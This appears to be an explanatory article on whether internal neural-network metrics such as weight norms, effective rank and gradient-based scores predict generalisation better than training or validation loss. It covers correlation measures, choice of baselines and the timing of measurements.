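# Testing whether internal neural-network metrics predict generalisation better than the loss does

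## Why a strong correlation with test performance is not enough

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network makes few mistakes on a collection of examples. People usually want the network to generalise, meaning to perform well on examples outside that collection. Researchers can measure generalisation directly by testing the network on new labelled examples, but labels cost money and a test score does not explain why one network does better than another. So they also compute internal metrics, which are numbers calculated from the network's weights, activations or gradients, and propose them as signs of how well the network generalises.

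Researchers usually support an internal metric by training many networks, computing the metric for each, and showing that it correlates with performance on unseen data. This correlation is not enough to show that the metric is useful, because the average error on the training data may predict that performance just as well. The average error also takes much less computation, and almost every training program already reports it.

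### Losses and the generalisation gap

A loss is a score for mistakes, and lower is better. For a network that sorts images into classes the common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. That comes to 0.11 when the probability is 90 per cent and 0.69 when it is 50 per cent. The training loss is the average over the $n$ training examples:

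$$L_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is the loss on that example. The validation loss is the same average over labelled examples that the developers keep out of training and use for decisions, such as when to stop training or which of twenty networks to keep. These decisions favour networks that happen to do well on the validation examples, so the chosen network's validation loss tends to be lower than its loss on new examples. The developers therefore use a further set of examples for the final assessment, and the average over that set is the test loss. Many studies report error (the share of wrong answers) or accuracy instead of loss.

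The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss, or the corresponding difference in accuracy. Strictly, the gap compares the training loss with the expected loss over everything the data source could produce, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that the test loss only estimates this expectation. For example, with 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.3 percentage points, so two networks 0.2 points apart may well rank in the opposite order on a new test set.

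A run is one complete training of one network, with one random seed and one set of hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that are chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is the saved state of the network at some point in a run.

### What an internal metric looks like

The simplest examples are computed from the weights. The Frobenius norm of a layer's weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it measures how large the weights are overall. The spectral norm is the matrix's largest singular value, where the singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along its principal directions. A matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3 and 4, so its Frobenius norm is 5 and its spectral norm is 4.

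Activations are the outputs of the network's units when it processes an input. A popular metric here is the effective rank, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, applied to image networks that learn without labels. Collect the activations for many inputs in a matrix, compute the singular values, divide each by their sum to get proportions $p_k$, and calculate

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

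Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that the activations use. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, singular values in the proportions 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, and a single non-zero value gives 1.

A gradient describes how the loss on an example would change if a weight changed slightly, and training uses gradients to decide which way to move each weight. In *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) defined the gradient signal-to-noise ratio of a weight as the squared mean of its gradient across examples, divided by the variance. If four examples give gradients of 3, 1, 3 and 1, the mean is 2, the variance is 1 and the ratio is 4. If the gradients are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the ratio is 0.25. The metric is based on the idea that when the gradients from different examples point in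 the same direction, the update probably reflects a pattern that unseen examples share.

### Measuring correlation

Pearson's coefficient $r$ measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For a metric $g$ and a performance score $a$ over a set of networks,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. In a typical case, *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a measure of how much a network compresses its representations correlated with accuracy across 52 pretrained image networks, at −0.64 on one dataset and −0.65 on another. A straight-line fit to that measure therefore accounts for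 about two fifths of the variance in accuracy on each dataset.

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks, so it measures how closely two orderings agree, regardless of the shape of the curve. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) uses it because a metric for comparing networks only has to put them in the right order. If the metric takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 while the test loss takes 1, 2, 4, 8, Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is 0.96.

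Kendall's coefficient, $\tau$, also uses only the order of the networks, but compares them in pairs. It is the number of pairs that the metric and the target put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. With no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.5 means that the metric and the target agree on the order of three pairs in four.

### Why almost anything correlates

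Within a single training run, a metric can correlate strongly with test loss simply because both change steadily as training proceeds. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) computed the overall weight norm at 104 checkpoints of a 220-million-parameter T5 language model. The norm grew with the square root of the number of training steps ($r^2 = 1.00$). If the test loss fell from each checkpoint to the next, Spearman's correlation between weight norm and test loss would be exactly −1. The number of training steps and the total electricity used would have the same correlation with test loss, though neither explains why a model generalises.

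The gradient signal-to-noise ratio also has this kind of trend. In Liu and colleagues' deep networks, it started low, rose early in training and stayed high.

Comparing finished runs doesn't remove the problem, since some runs have learned more than others. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models and measured the effective rank of the final weight matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each word or word fragment. Training on more text raised the effective rank and lowered the loss. Across the whole collection, higher effective rank therefore tended to accompany lower loss, whether or not it contributed to the improvement.

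A metric can correlate with the generalisation gap even if it carries no information beyond a network's depth (its number of layers). For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers. They considered a hypothetical metric that reflects depth and is random between networks of equal depth. On their collection, it would reach a $\tau$ of 0.362 with the generalisation gap, which means it would put about 68 pairs in 100 in the right order.

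Some metrics do not simply follow the loss, which matters because a metric that did could not predict generalisation any better than the loss does. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the effective rank of activations through the training of two families of language models. The loss fell almost steadily, while the effective rank fell, rose two- to threefold and then fell again. Liu and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that the gradient ratio stayed low throughout. Earlier researchers had shown that networks can drive the training loss to zero on random labels, so in at least this extreme case a gradient metric separates networks that the training loss may not. This does not show whether such a metric also separates ordinary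 runs.

### Tracking, adding and explaining

Researchers who report a correlation often switch between three claims about their metric: that it tracks performance, that it provides information the loss does not, and that it helps to explain or cause generalisation. Each claim needs different evidence.

A raw correlation is enough for tracking, provided the runs resemble those on which people will use the metric. Tracking alone can be valuable when the loss is a poor guide to the network's quality, as in Garrido and colleagues' label-free setting. Choosing hyperparameters by effective rank there recovered most of the performance that researchers had obtained by tuning with labels. But Garrido and colleagues advise comparing only runs of the same training method, and they describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

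To show that a metric adds information, a study needs a baseline, an easily computed quantity that the metric has to improve on. The study then checks whether adding the metric to the baseline improves predictions of the outcome, ideally on runs that were not used to fit the predictor. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) did this for 23,788 short runs in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*. They added the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, the growth of the weights and similar signals to a forecast that already used the curves of training loss and accuracy. The forecast improved in all six combinations of architecture and dataset, by amounts that ranged from practically negligible to substantial. A related tool is the partial correlation, the correlation that remains after removing from each quantity the part that the baseline predicts. *Do Generalisation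 Results Generalise?* (2025) uses it for language models because a model that does well on familiar data tends to do well on unfamiliar data too, so the raw correlation between results on two unfamiliar test sets would mostly reflect performance on familiar data.

Showing that a metric affects generalisation requires an intervention, or something close to one, that changes the metric while holding other influences fixed, to see whether generalisation changes too. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same correlation can arise if a hyperparameter lowers the metric and this narrows the generalisation gap, or if the hyperparameter affects the metric and the gap separately. The obvious experiment is to add a term to the training objective that lowers the metric. They note that a failure would prove little, because the extra term can make training harder and ordinary training may already be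 lowering the metric.

A counterexample can still weaken a causal explanation. Some small language models get worse late in training, and earlier researchers attributed this to a low effective rank in the final weight matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model of the same size in which the effective rank fell substantially but the loss did not get worse. So low effective rank alone does not cause the decline. However, the rank fell gradually in their model and abruptly in the earlier one, so a sudden collapse might still be harmful.

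Even a metric that causally affects generalisation may tell us nothing beyond what the loss does. Suppose small weights improve generalisation only by lowering the training loss. Then someone who already knows the training loss learns nothing more about generalisation from the size of the weights. Conversely, a metric that is just a by-product of good training could improve predictions without causing better generalisation.

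### The gap and the test error are different targets

A metric also has to predict something in particular, and much of this literature has aimed at the gap. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) is explicit about it: the target is the difference between training and test accuracy at the end of training. A person choosing a network wants low test error, and the test error is the training error plus the gap. Here are two networks that the two targets rank in opposite orders:

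| Network | Training error | Gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8 points | 10% |
| B | 12% | 3 points | 15% |

A is the better network even though B has the smaller gap. At the extreme, a network that guesses at random among ten classes has a gap of about zero, because its error is about 90 per cent on both seen and unseen examples.

Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, turned this into a general argument. Suppose a metric ranks the gaps perfectly and we also know both training errors exactly. We still cannot tell which model is better, because that depends on the sizes of the gaps and a ranking gives only their order. A is better only if its gap exceeds B's by less than its advantage in training error, which is 10 points here. In the table, A's gap is 5 points larger than B's, so A is better. If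 A's gap were 14 points, it would be 11 points larger than B's. A's test error would then be 16 per cent and B would be better, even though the ranking of the gaps and the training errors had not changed.

The difficulty disappears when all the networks have the same training error, because then the gap and the test error rank them in the same order. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that once the training loss is small, only the gap is left to worry about. Jiang and colleagues trained each of their image classifiers until the training loss reached a fixed threshold, which keeps the two targets close together. This is rarely possible in language tasks, because the datasets are so large that the training error usually stays well above zero.

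Yang and colleagues then checked whether the problem occurs in practice. They trained 360 Transformers, the standard architecture for language, to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, the learning rate, the width and the depth. For each run, they calculated Spearman's correlation across epochs between each of 28 metrics and both the test BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, and the gap between training and test BLEU. Most of the metrics based on the size of the weights correlated well with the gap, but their correlation with test BLEU often had the wrong sign. Metrics based on the shape of the singular-value distribution correlated better with test BLEU.

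The reversal is probably due to trends that coincide during training. As training proceeds, the weights grow, the network fits its training sentences more closely and the generalisation gap widens, while the test score usually keeps improving. Large weights therefore correlate with a large gap, as theory predicts, but also with better translation. Yang and colleagues note that flipping the metric's sign would not fix this, because other studies find a strong correlation in the opposite direction.

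Their positive result deserves some caution for the same reason. A step counter can also correlate well with test performance across the epochs of one run. None of the 28 metrics is the training or validation loss, so the experiment compares internal metrics only with each other and doesn't show whether any of them adds information beyond the loss. The shape metrics also held up across separate runs that differed in learning rate or amount of data. But when the collection included runs with very large learning rates, the overall trend could be the reverse of the trend within each group, and on 51 pretrained language models no metric showed a particularly strong rank correlation.

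Effective rank is also ambiguous for networks trained on images, because whether a high value is good depends on whether the target is test accuracy or the generalisation gap. Jaegerman and colleagues found that, for networks trained on a standard set of small images, a higher effective rank went with both higher test accuracy and a larger gap. Past a certain point, the accuracy levelled off and the gap kept growing.

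*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a metric that correlates with generalisation also helps to choose a network. The researchers trained pools of 48 networks on molecular, protein and drug-response data, then chose one network from each pool for use on data unlike the training set. Their metric, based on the average squared size of the activations, had a correlation of roughly 0.16 to 0.35 with the generalisation gap on the molecular tasks after they controlled for architecture and learning rate. On those tasks, it chose networks about as well as the validation loss did, but it gave no consistent help on the tasks where the validation loss was no longer a good guide. On one protein task, the metric's choices had a lower squared error than validation-based choices in all 20 repetitions. However,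 the typical network it picked had 99.8 per cent of its units permanently at zero and predicted nearly the same value for every protein, which was close to the best available guess by squared error but useless for telling which proteins were better than others.

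## Choosing the baseline the metric has to beat

The meaning of a good result depends on the baseline. For example, Naik and colleagues' forecast already included whole curves of training loss and accuracy, which are harder to improve on than a single loss value.

A metric can beat a baseline by predicting the target more accurately on its own, or by making predictions more accurate when combined with the baseline. A metric that predicts worse than the baseline can still do the latter. Suppose the baseline's correlation with test loss is 0.9, the metric's is 0.4, and the two are uncorrelated with each other. The baseline alone accounts for 81 per cent of the variance in test loss, and the two together account for 97 per cent.

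### Training loss and training speed

The easiest baseline to compute is the training loss at the same epoch as the metric. A metric that predicts generalisation better than this loss reflects more than how closely the network fits its training data. This baseline is easy to beat when every network fits its data almost perfectly, because the training losses differ too little to predict generalisation.

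When the baseline is a linear regression that includes the training loss, it matters less whether the target is the test loss or the generalisation gap. The two targets differ only by the training loss, so the regression leaves the same residuals for both. Adding the metric therefore reduces the squared error by the same amount, provided that the baseline uses the training loss from which the gap was calculated.

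Two networks can also have different loss curves but the same final training loss. Suppose network A's average losses over four epochs are 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, and network B's are 2.0, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.5. Both end at 0.5, but A's losses add up to 4.1 and B's to 5.1, because A learned faster.

Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, gave a reason to expect that faster learners generalise better. They start from the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the whole training set before learning from any of it. Its logarithm splits into one term per example:

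$$\log P(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(\mathcal{D}_i \mid \mathcal{D}_{<i})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is example $i$ and $\mathcal{D}_{<i}$ are the examples before it. Each term scores the model's prediction for an example it has not seen yet, so a model that learns to predict well from few examples gets a high total. With the sign reversed, each term is a loss, and the total is the area under a training curve.

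Lyle and colleagues proved that a sum of training losses gives a lower bound on this quantity for linear models, if training restarts and runs to convergence each time an example is added to the data. They extended the result to infinitely wide networks. Ordinary training passes over the same examples many times, so the proof doesn't cover it. They offer what they call preliminary evidence for this case. Among small networks that classify pictures of clothes, the sum of training losses correlated strongly with test loss.

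In *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (2020), Ru, Schut and colleagues turned the idea into a tool for choosing between architectures. Write $\bar L_t$ for the average training loss over epoch $t$. After $T$ epochs they calculate one of three estimates:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar L_t \qquad\quad \sum_{t=T-E+1}^{T}\bar L_t \qquad\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,T-t}\,\bar L_t$$

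These are the plain sum, the sum over the last $E$ epochs, and a weighted sum that favours later epochs. The sum over the last $E$ epochs worked best with $E = 1$, which makes it the average training loss over the latest epoch. For the weighted sum, Ru and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so a loss from 100 epochs ago keeps 90 per cent of its original weight and the result is close to the plain sum.

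They tested the estimates on thousands of image networks from several families of architectures, measuring each estimate's Spearman correlation with final test accuracy. In the first half of training, the recent and weighted sums of training loss ranked the networks better than every other metric, including validation accuracy at the same epoch. The other metrics also included three scores calculated before training, from gradients or from how the network responds to different inputs. Two of these scores ranked one family well, but the training-loss sums ranked it better after six or seven epochs. One of the two had a correlation of 0.74 on that family but below 0.2 on another.

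A few epochs of ordinary training loss can beat internal metrics that researchers designed to predict generalisation. However, all the networks in each comparison had the same hyperparameters, and Ru and colleagues left comparisons across different hyperparameters to future work. Changing the hyperparameters can easily break the link between fast learning and good generalisation. For example, dropout, which switches off random units during training, usually raises the training loss but often lowers the test loss.

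### Early validation loss

Validation loss is usually harder to beat than training loss because it measures the same thing as the target, on the same kind of data, and so includes the generalisation gap. By the end of training, it differs from the test loss mainly by sampling error, so a metric can add little. Earlier in training, how much a metric can add depends on the epoch at which researchers take the baseline.

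Ru and colleagues' results go against this expectation for the first half of training. But their validation baselines were the accuracy at one epoch, which ignores changes in the network's confidence, and the sum of all validation losses so far, which includes out-of-date losses from the first epochs. They did not include the latest validation loss on its own. Later in training, once networks began to overfit (to improve on the training data but not on new data), validation accuracy predicted better than the training-loss estimates did. Because these results are mixed, a study should report both the training loss and the validation loss as baselines. The validation loss minus the training loss is also a direct estimate of the current gap, so a metric that is claimed to predict the gap has to do so better than this difference does.

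Developers already use early validation results to save computation. In successive halving, they start many runs, train each one briefly, discard those with the worst validation loss and train the rest for longer. Despite the name, they need not discard exactly half. Suppose 81 runs start with one epoch each. The best 27 continue to epoch 3, the best 9 to epoch 9, the best 3 to epoch 27 and the best one to epoch 81. This takes 297 epochs, compared with 6,561 for training every run to the end.

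The procedure fails when the run that would have finished best starts slowly, as a run with a low learning rate may. An internal metric would help if it identified such runs while their validation loss was still high. To test this, researchers could run the procedure with the validation loss alone and again with the metric added, using the same amount of computation each time, and compare the test losses of the surviving runs. Ru and colleagues did something similar with their training-speed estimate, using it within two standard search methods to score candidate architectures after 10 of 200 epochs. In the same amount of time, the searches found better architectures with this estimate than with early or final validation accuracy.

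An extrapolated learning curve is an even stronger baseline because it uses the trend in the loss as well as its current value. Suppose one network's validation loss at epochs 1, 2 and 4 is 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75, and another's is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75. The curve $0.5 + 1/t$ fits the first network's losses, and $0.7 + 0.2/t$ fits the second's. Extrapolated to epoch 20, the curves give losses of 0.55 and 0.71. A metric that separates these networks at epoch 4 beats the current validation loss, but it may only reflect the slope of the learning curve. The extrapolator in Ru and colleagues' comparison had to be fitted on 100 fully trained networks. Training them takes a lot of compute for someone starting a search, but a researcher testing a metric usually has finished runs already.

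### Metrics that need no validation data

Researchers who offer a metric as a substitute for the validation set can object that validation loss is an unfair baseline, because it uses labelled examples that the metric doesn't need and that could have gone into training. Where labels exist, the baseline still seems fair, because anyone who has labelled examples can set some aside and would do so if that produced a better network. To account for the objection, though, the comparison has to hold the total number of labelled examples fixed, so that a developer who uses the metric can also train on the examples that validation would set aside.

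Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, made this comparison. Their metric uses only the weights of the network's final layer, $w$. For each training example they take the negative gradient $g_i$, which is the direction in which training on that example would move those weights, and calculate its cosine similarity with the weights themselves:

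$$\gamma_i = \frac{g_i \cdot w}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the example would move the weights further in the direction they already point, 0 if it would move them at right angles, and −1 if it would move them straight back. Hölzl and colleagues collect the scores over an epoch and calculate

$$\text{GWA} = \frac{\text{mean of } \gamma_i}{K + 1.2}$$

where $K$ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how much the distribution depends on extreme values. It is zero for a bell curve. With a mean of 0.3, gradient-weight alignment (GWA) is 0.25 when $K$ is 0 and 0.1 when $K$ is 1.8, so a few examples with extreme scores pull it down. The stopping rule keeps the network from the point where GWA was highest, ignoring the first tenth of training. The metric is cheap: on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, it added about 2.5 seconds per epoch,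 while checking a validation set of 1 per cent of the data took 16.

Hölzl and colleagues compared this rule with validation sets of 10 per cent and 1 per cent of the data, and with two methods that need no validation set. LabelWave tracks how many training predictions change between epochs, and Gradient Disparity measures how far apart the gradients of different batches are. The researchers trained two architectures on ImageNet and on a set of small images with varying shares of wrong labels, and averaged three runs. The networks chosen by GWA had higher test accuracy than those chosen with the 10 per cent validation set in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.75 percentage points, but beat those chosen with the 1 per cent set in only 5 of 12. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because the results on three different ImageNet test sets come from the same trained networks.

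GWA's advantage over the 10 per cent validation set seems to come from the extra training data. When Hölzl and colleagues gave every method a training set of the same size, the 10 per cent validation set did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.35 points. GWA is therefore slightly worse at choosing when to stop, but it frees a tenth of the data for training. A developer can get most of that benefit by holding back only 1 per cent for validation. With spare computing time, they could also find the best stopping point with a validation set and then retrain on all the data.

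Hölzl and colleagues didn't test the training loss as a stopping rule, or check whether GWA improves predictions based on the training or validation loss. They found that GWA had a rank correlation of 0.97 with validation accuracy and 0.56 with training accuracy while a network was overfitting to wrong labels, so GWA doesn't just reflect training accuracy. The evidence across runs is weaker. GWA correlated strongly with final test accuracy, but the runs differed in how many of their labels were wrong. Wrong labels lower test accuracy and make the training data harder to fit, so the training loss might have distinguished these runs too. When all the labels were random, GWA rose sharply while the network memorised them, then fell.

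A supposedly validation-free metric is sometimes computed from validation labels. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, propose using the size of the final layer's gradient to choose checkpoints. They calculate this gradient by multiplying the final layer's inputs by the differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct labels. They found an average correlation of 0.88 between gradient size and loss in seven image classifiers, but this is partly because the loss depends on the same differences. In an experiment on outlining objects in photographs, they calculated the gradients on 500 labelled validation images. The same images and labels are enough to calculate a validation loss, so that is the obvious baseline there. Wu and Summa call their experiments illustrative and leave rigorous tests to a later paper.

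### Weight norm, parameter count and hyperparameters

The weight norm is one useful baseline that doesn't involve the loss. Many metrics grow simply because the weights do. For example, doubling every entry of a matrix doubles its spectral norm but leaves its effective rank unchanged. A metric that predicts generalisation better than the weight norm reflects more than the overall size of the weights. The weight norm can also stand in for training time, since it often rises steadily during training.

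If a researcher varies the depth and the learning rate, those hyperparameters, which are known before training starts, may predict generalisation well on their own. A metric can then do well just by reflecting them, as in Jiang and colleagues' example of a metric that depends only on depth. A metric that predicts generalisation better than the hyperparameters do must reflect something else about the run, such as the effect of the random seed.

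Parameter count matters most as a baseline when comparing published models, because larger models tend to perform better. Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*. They tried to predict how much accuracy a model loses on data unlike its training data, using only statistics of its weights, most of them based on singular values. They sorted 116 models for text, images, proteins, sound and other data into 15 groups by architecture and training method. For each group they chose one statistic, calculated its Spearman correlation with the drop in accuracy leaving out each model in turn, and took the median. The average absolute correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.69 for the logarithm of parameter count.

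Bae and colleagues report that their chosen statistic matched or outperformed parameter count in 13 of the 15 groups. By the strength of the correlation alone, the count is nine wins, two ties and four losses. These are the four groups in which parameter count had the stronger correlation:

| Group | Chosen weight statistic | Parameter count | Counted as a win for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Transformers trained on captions | +0.750 | −0.865 | weight statistic |
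| Image Transformers trained on class labels | +0.714 | −0.950 | weight statistic |
| Convolutional image networks | −0.829 | −0.918 | parameter count |
| Mamba language models | +0.800 | +1.000 | parameter count |

In the two groups of image Transformers, larger models lost less accuracy. Bae and colleagues had specified the opposite direction, so they counted parameter count as having failed. The direction they specified fits the weight statistic, for which higher values went with larger losses of accuracy, but that is no reason to expect the same of size. Their rule would make sense if someone had predicted in advance that larger image models would lose more accuracy, because anyone who followed that prediction would choose the worst models. Larger models lost less accuracy in all five groups of image models, and for the convolutional networks Bae and colleagues accept this direction as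 a well-known benefit of scale. A correlation of −0.950 ranks the models better than one of +0.714, as long as the user knows which way to read it.

The rule also gives the weight statistics an advantage over parameter count, because Bae and colleagues chose each group's statistic using the same accuracy losses that they then used to score it. They acknowledge that their significance tests don't correct for choosing the statistic and its sign in this way. The advantage can be large in small groups, and four of the groups contain only five models. With ten unrelated statistics and five models, the chance that at least one statistic reaches a correlation of 0.8 in either direction is about 76 per cent. The real candidates overlap, so the chance here is lower but still substantial. When Bae and colleagues used a single weight statistic for every group, the best one averaged 0.72, which cuts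 the lead over parameter count from 0.14 to 0.04.

The strongest evidence for the weight statistics comes from a group of 11 protein models. Stable rank, the chosen statistic and a relative of effective rank, had a correlation of −0.89 in this group, while parameter count had a correlation of only 0.15, so size doesn't explain the result. But in an earlier list of models, what appears to be the same statistic had a correlation of +0.75 for the protein group, which suggests that the sign depends on which models are included.

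Bae and colleagues also recorded predictions for three new families of models before testing them, and all three predicted directions were correct. This is better evidence, because nobody could have chosen the direction to fit the result. However, two of the three tests compared only two models each, and in both they predicted that the larger model would be more robust. Anyone who assumed that larger models are more robust would have made the same predictions. The third test covered 11 models of brain recordings and found a correlation of 0.82.

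These comparisons test each predictor separately, so none of them shows whether a weight statistic adds information beyond parameter count. A partial correlation would address that, but five models are too few to estimate one reliably.

The baseline a study needs depends on what the researchers claim for their metric:

| Claim about the metric | Minimum baseline | Stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
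| It predicts final test loss from an early checkpoint | Training loss averaged over the latest epoch | Latest validation loss and a curve fitted to all losses so far |
| It predicts the generalisation gap | Training loss at the same checkpoint | Validation loss minus training loss |
| It helps to discard weak runs early | Successive halving on validation loss | Successive halving on extrapolated curves, with equal computation |
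| It replaces a validation set for deciding when to stop | Training to the end on all the data | A 1 per cent validation set taken from the same labelled data |
| It reflects the structure of the weights | Weight norm | Weight norm, training loss and number of training steps |
| It ranks published models | Parameter count, with its sign chosen in the same way as the metric's | Parameter count, amount of training data and accuracy on familiar data |
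| It reflects more than the training settings | The hyperparameters that varied between runs | Those hyperparameters plus training and validation loss |

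## Choosing the epoch

Even the right baseline is easy to beat if researchers measure it at the wrong point in training. Validation loss at epoch 1 is a different predictor from validation loss at epoch 50, and most internal metrics also mean different things early and late in a run.

### Three times in every comparison

Every comparison involves one epoch for measuring the metric, one for the baseline and one for the target. If researchers use the effective rank and the validation loss at epoch 20 to predict the test loss at epoch 100, these epochs are 20, 20 and 100.

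The baseline loss should be measured at least as late in training as the metric, because anyone who has the network at epoch 20 can also calculate its loss at epoch 20. Suppose the validation loss has a correlation of 0.4 with the final test loss at epoch 1 and 0.9 at epoch 20. Adding random noise to the epoch-20 validation loss could produce a "metric" with a correlation of 0.8. This metric is only a degraded copy of the loss, but it predicts the final test loss much better than the epoch-1 loss does. If the epoch-1 loss is related to the final loss only through the epoch-20 loss, the metric's partial correlation with the final loss is about 0.76 after controlling for the epoch-1 loss. Controlling for the epoch-20 loss instead reduces it to zero.

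If the claim is that the metric predicts future performance, the target has to be measured later than both the metric and the loss. In *Variational Distributional Neuron* (2026), an internal metric measured after 3 epochs had a correlation of 0.58, across 24 trial runs, with the best validation error from those same 3 epochs. This shows that the metric tracks current performance, but not whether it predicts a run's final error.

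Researchers also need a rule for choosing the epoch at which they measure the target, the test loss. If a run overfits after the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, this raises the test loss at the last epoch but not at that checkpoint. A metric that detects overfitting may therefore predict the last-epoch loss well and the best-checkpoint loss badly.

### Early in training

After one or two epochs, the loss varies widely between runs with different hyperparameters, and much of this variation lasts. *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2023) reports that, in a hyperparameter search on a regression problem, training every candidate for one epoch led to about the same final test error as training every candidate for 100 epochs, with 40 times fewer epochs in total. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) gives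 a reason: on every benchmark it covers, some of the best final models were already among the best early on. Naik and colleagues also made some of their forecasts after a single epoch.

The early loss is worse at separating the strong runs from each other. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a few epochs are enough to tell poor settings from good ones, but that finding the best often means training the top candidates to the end. An early metric would be most useful for choosing among these candidates. Researchers can check whether a metric helps with that choice by repeating their analysis on only the runs a developer would have kept, since almost any predictor looks good when many of the runs have very poor learning rates.

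Weight metrics have an extra problem early in training, because the weights start as random numbers and it takes time for what the network learns to outweigh the randomness. Jaegerman and colleagues measured this at each epoch while training ResNet34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are standard collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes. At first, none of their four metrics tracked the test accuracy or the generalisation gap. Effective rank and stable quality (which combines a layer's stable rank with its sensitivity to small errors) began to track them at around epoch 10, and the Frobenius and spectral norms only from around epoch 60. Filtering the random part out of the weight matrices made the metrics track performance better in the early epochs.

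Those results describe changes within a run. To find out when the metrics rank different runs correctly, Jaegerman and colleagues trained small convolutional networks for 70 epochs in 6,720 configurations, varying the optimiser, learning rate, layer widths and other settings. The metrics' correlations with test accuracy levelled off after about 10 epochs, and their correlations with the gap between training and test performance levelled off after about 40. The latter probably took longer because the gap is still small at epoch 10. Filtering the weights, which had helped within a run, weakened the correlations across runs.

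Neither epoch 10 nor epoch 40 is a safe choice in general. In another public collection of networks, different metrics predicted generalisation well after 12 epochs than after 90 or 200. Jaegerman and colleagues also didn't control for the loss. At epoch 10, the training and validation losses probably still differ a good deal between runs with different learning rates, so they might rank the runs as well as the metrics do.

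### Once the network fits its training data

Later in training, many networks fit their training data almost perfectly. Suppose 50 networks have training losses between 0.001 and 0.003, but test losses between 0.3 and 0.9. If the remaining differences in training loss are mostly noise, training loss might have a correlation of only 0.1 with both the metric and the test loss. Controlling for training loss would then reduce a correlation of 0.60 between the metric and the test loss only to 0.596, so the partial correlation would be hardly better evidence than the raw one.

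Correlations don't depend on scale, so tiny differences in training loss can still be informative. The logarithm of the loss, which spreads out values near zero, is worth trying, as are sums of earlier training losses such as those of Ru and colleagues. But the validation loss is the most important control at this stage, because it keeps changing after the training loss has flattened.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, studied a metric designed for this stage. It is a version of the negative log marginal likelihood, the quantity behind Lyle and colleagues' argument about training speed, rewritten so that it depends only on the final layer's weights. The derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ columns, the metric is

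$$F = \frac{\lambda}{2m}\lVert W\rVert_F^2 - \frac{1}{2m}\log\det(W^{\top}W) + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}$$

Lower values should mean a better network. The first term grows with the size of the weights, the second grows when some singular values are close to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Wilson and colleagues trained ResNet50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet34, for 200 epochs on each of the two CIFAR collections. Training accuracy reached 99 per cent by epoch 20 on one and epoch 25 on the other. They reported correlations of 0.927 and 0.984 between the metric and the test loss, though on CIFAR-10 they used a deeper layer, where the derivation doesn't strictly apply. When they trained a smaller network on randomly shuffled labels, the metric didn't distinguish the untrained network from the trained one, but it followed the test loss once the network had fitted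 the labels. This metric therefore became useful after the training loss had stopped being informative, whereas Jaegerman and colleagues' metrics became useful while the training loss probably still was.

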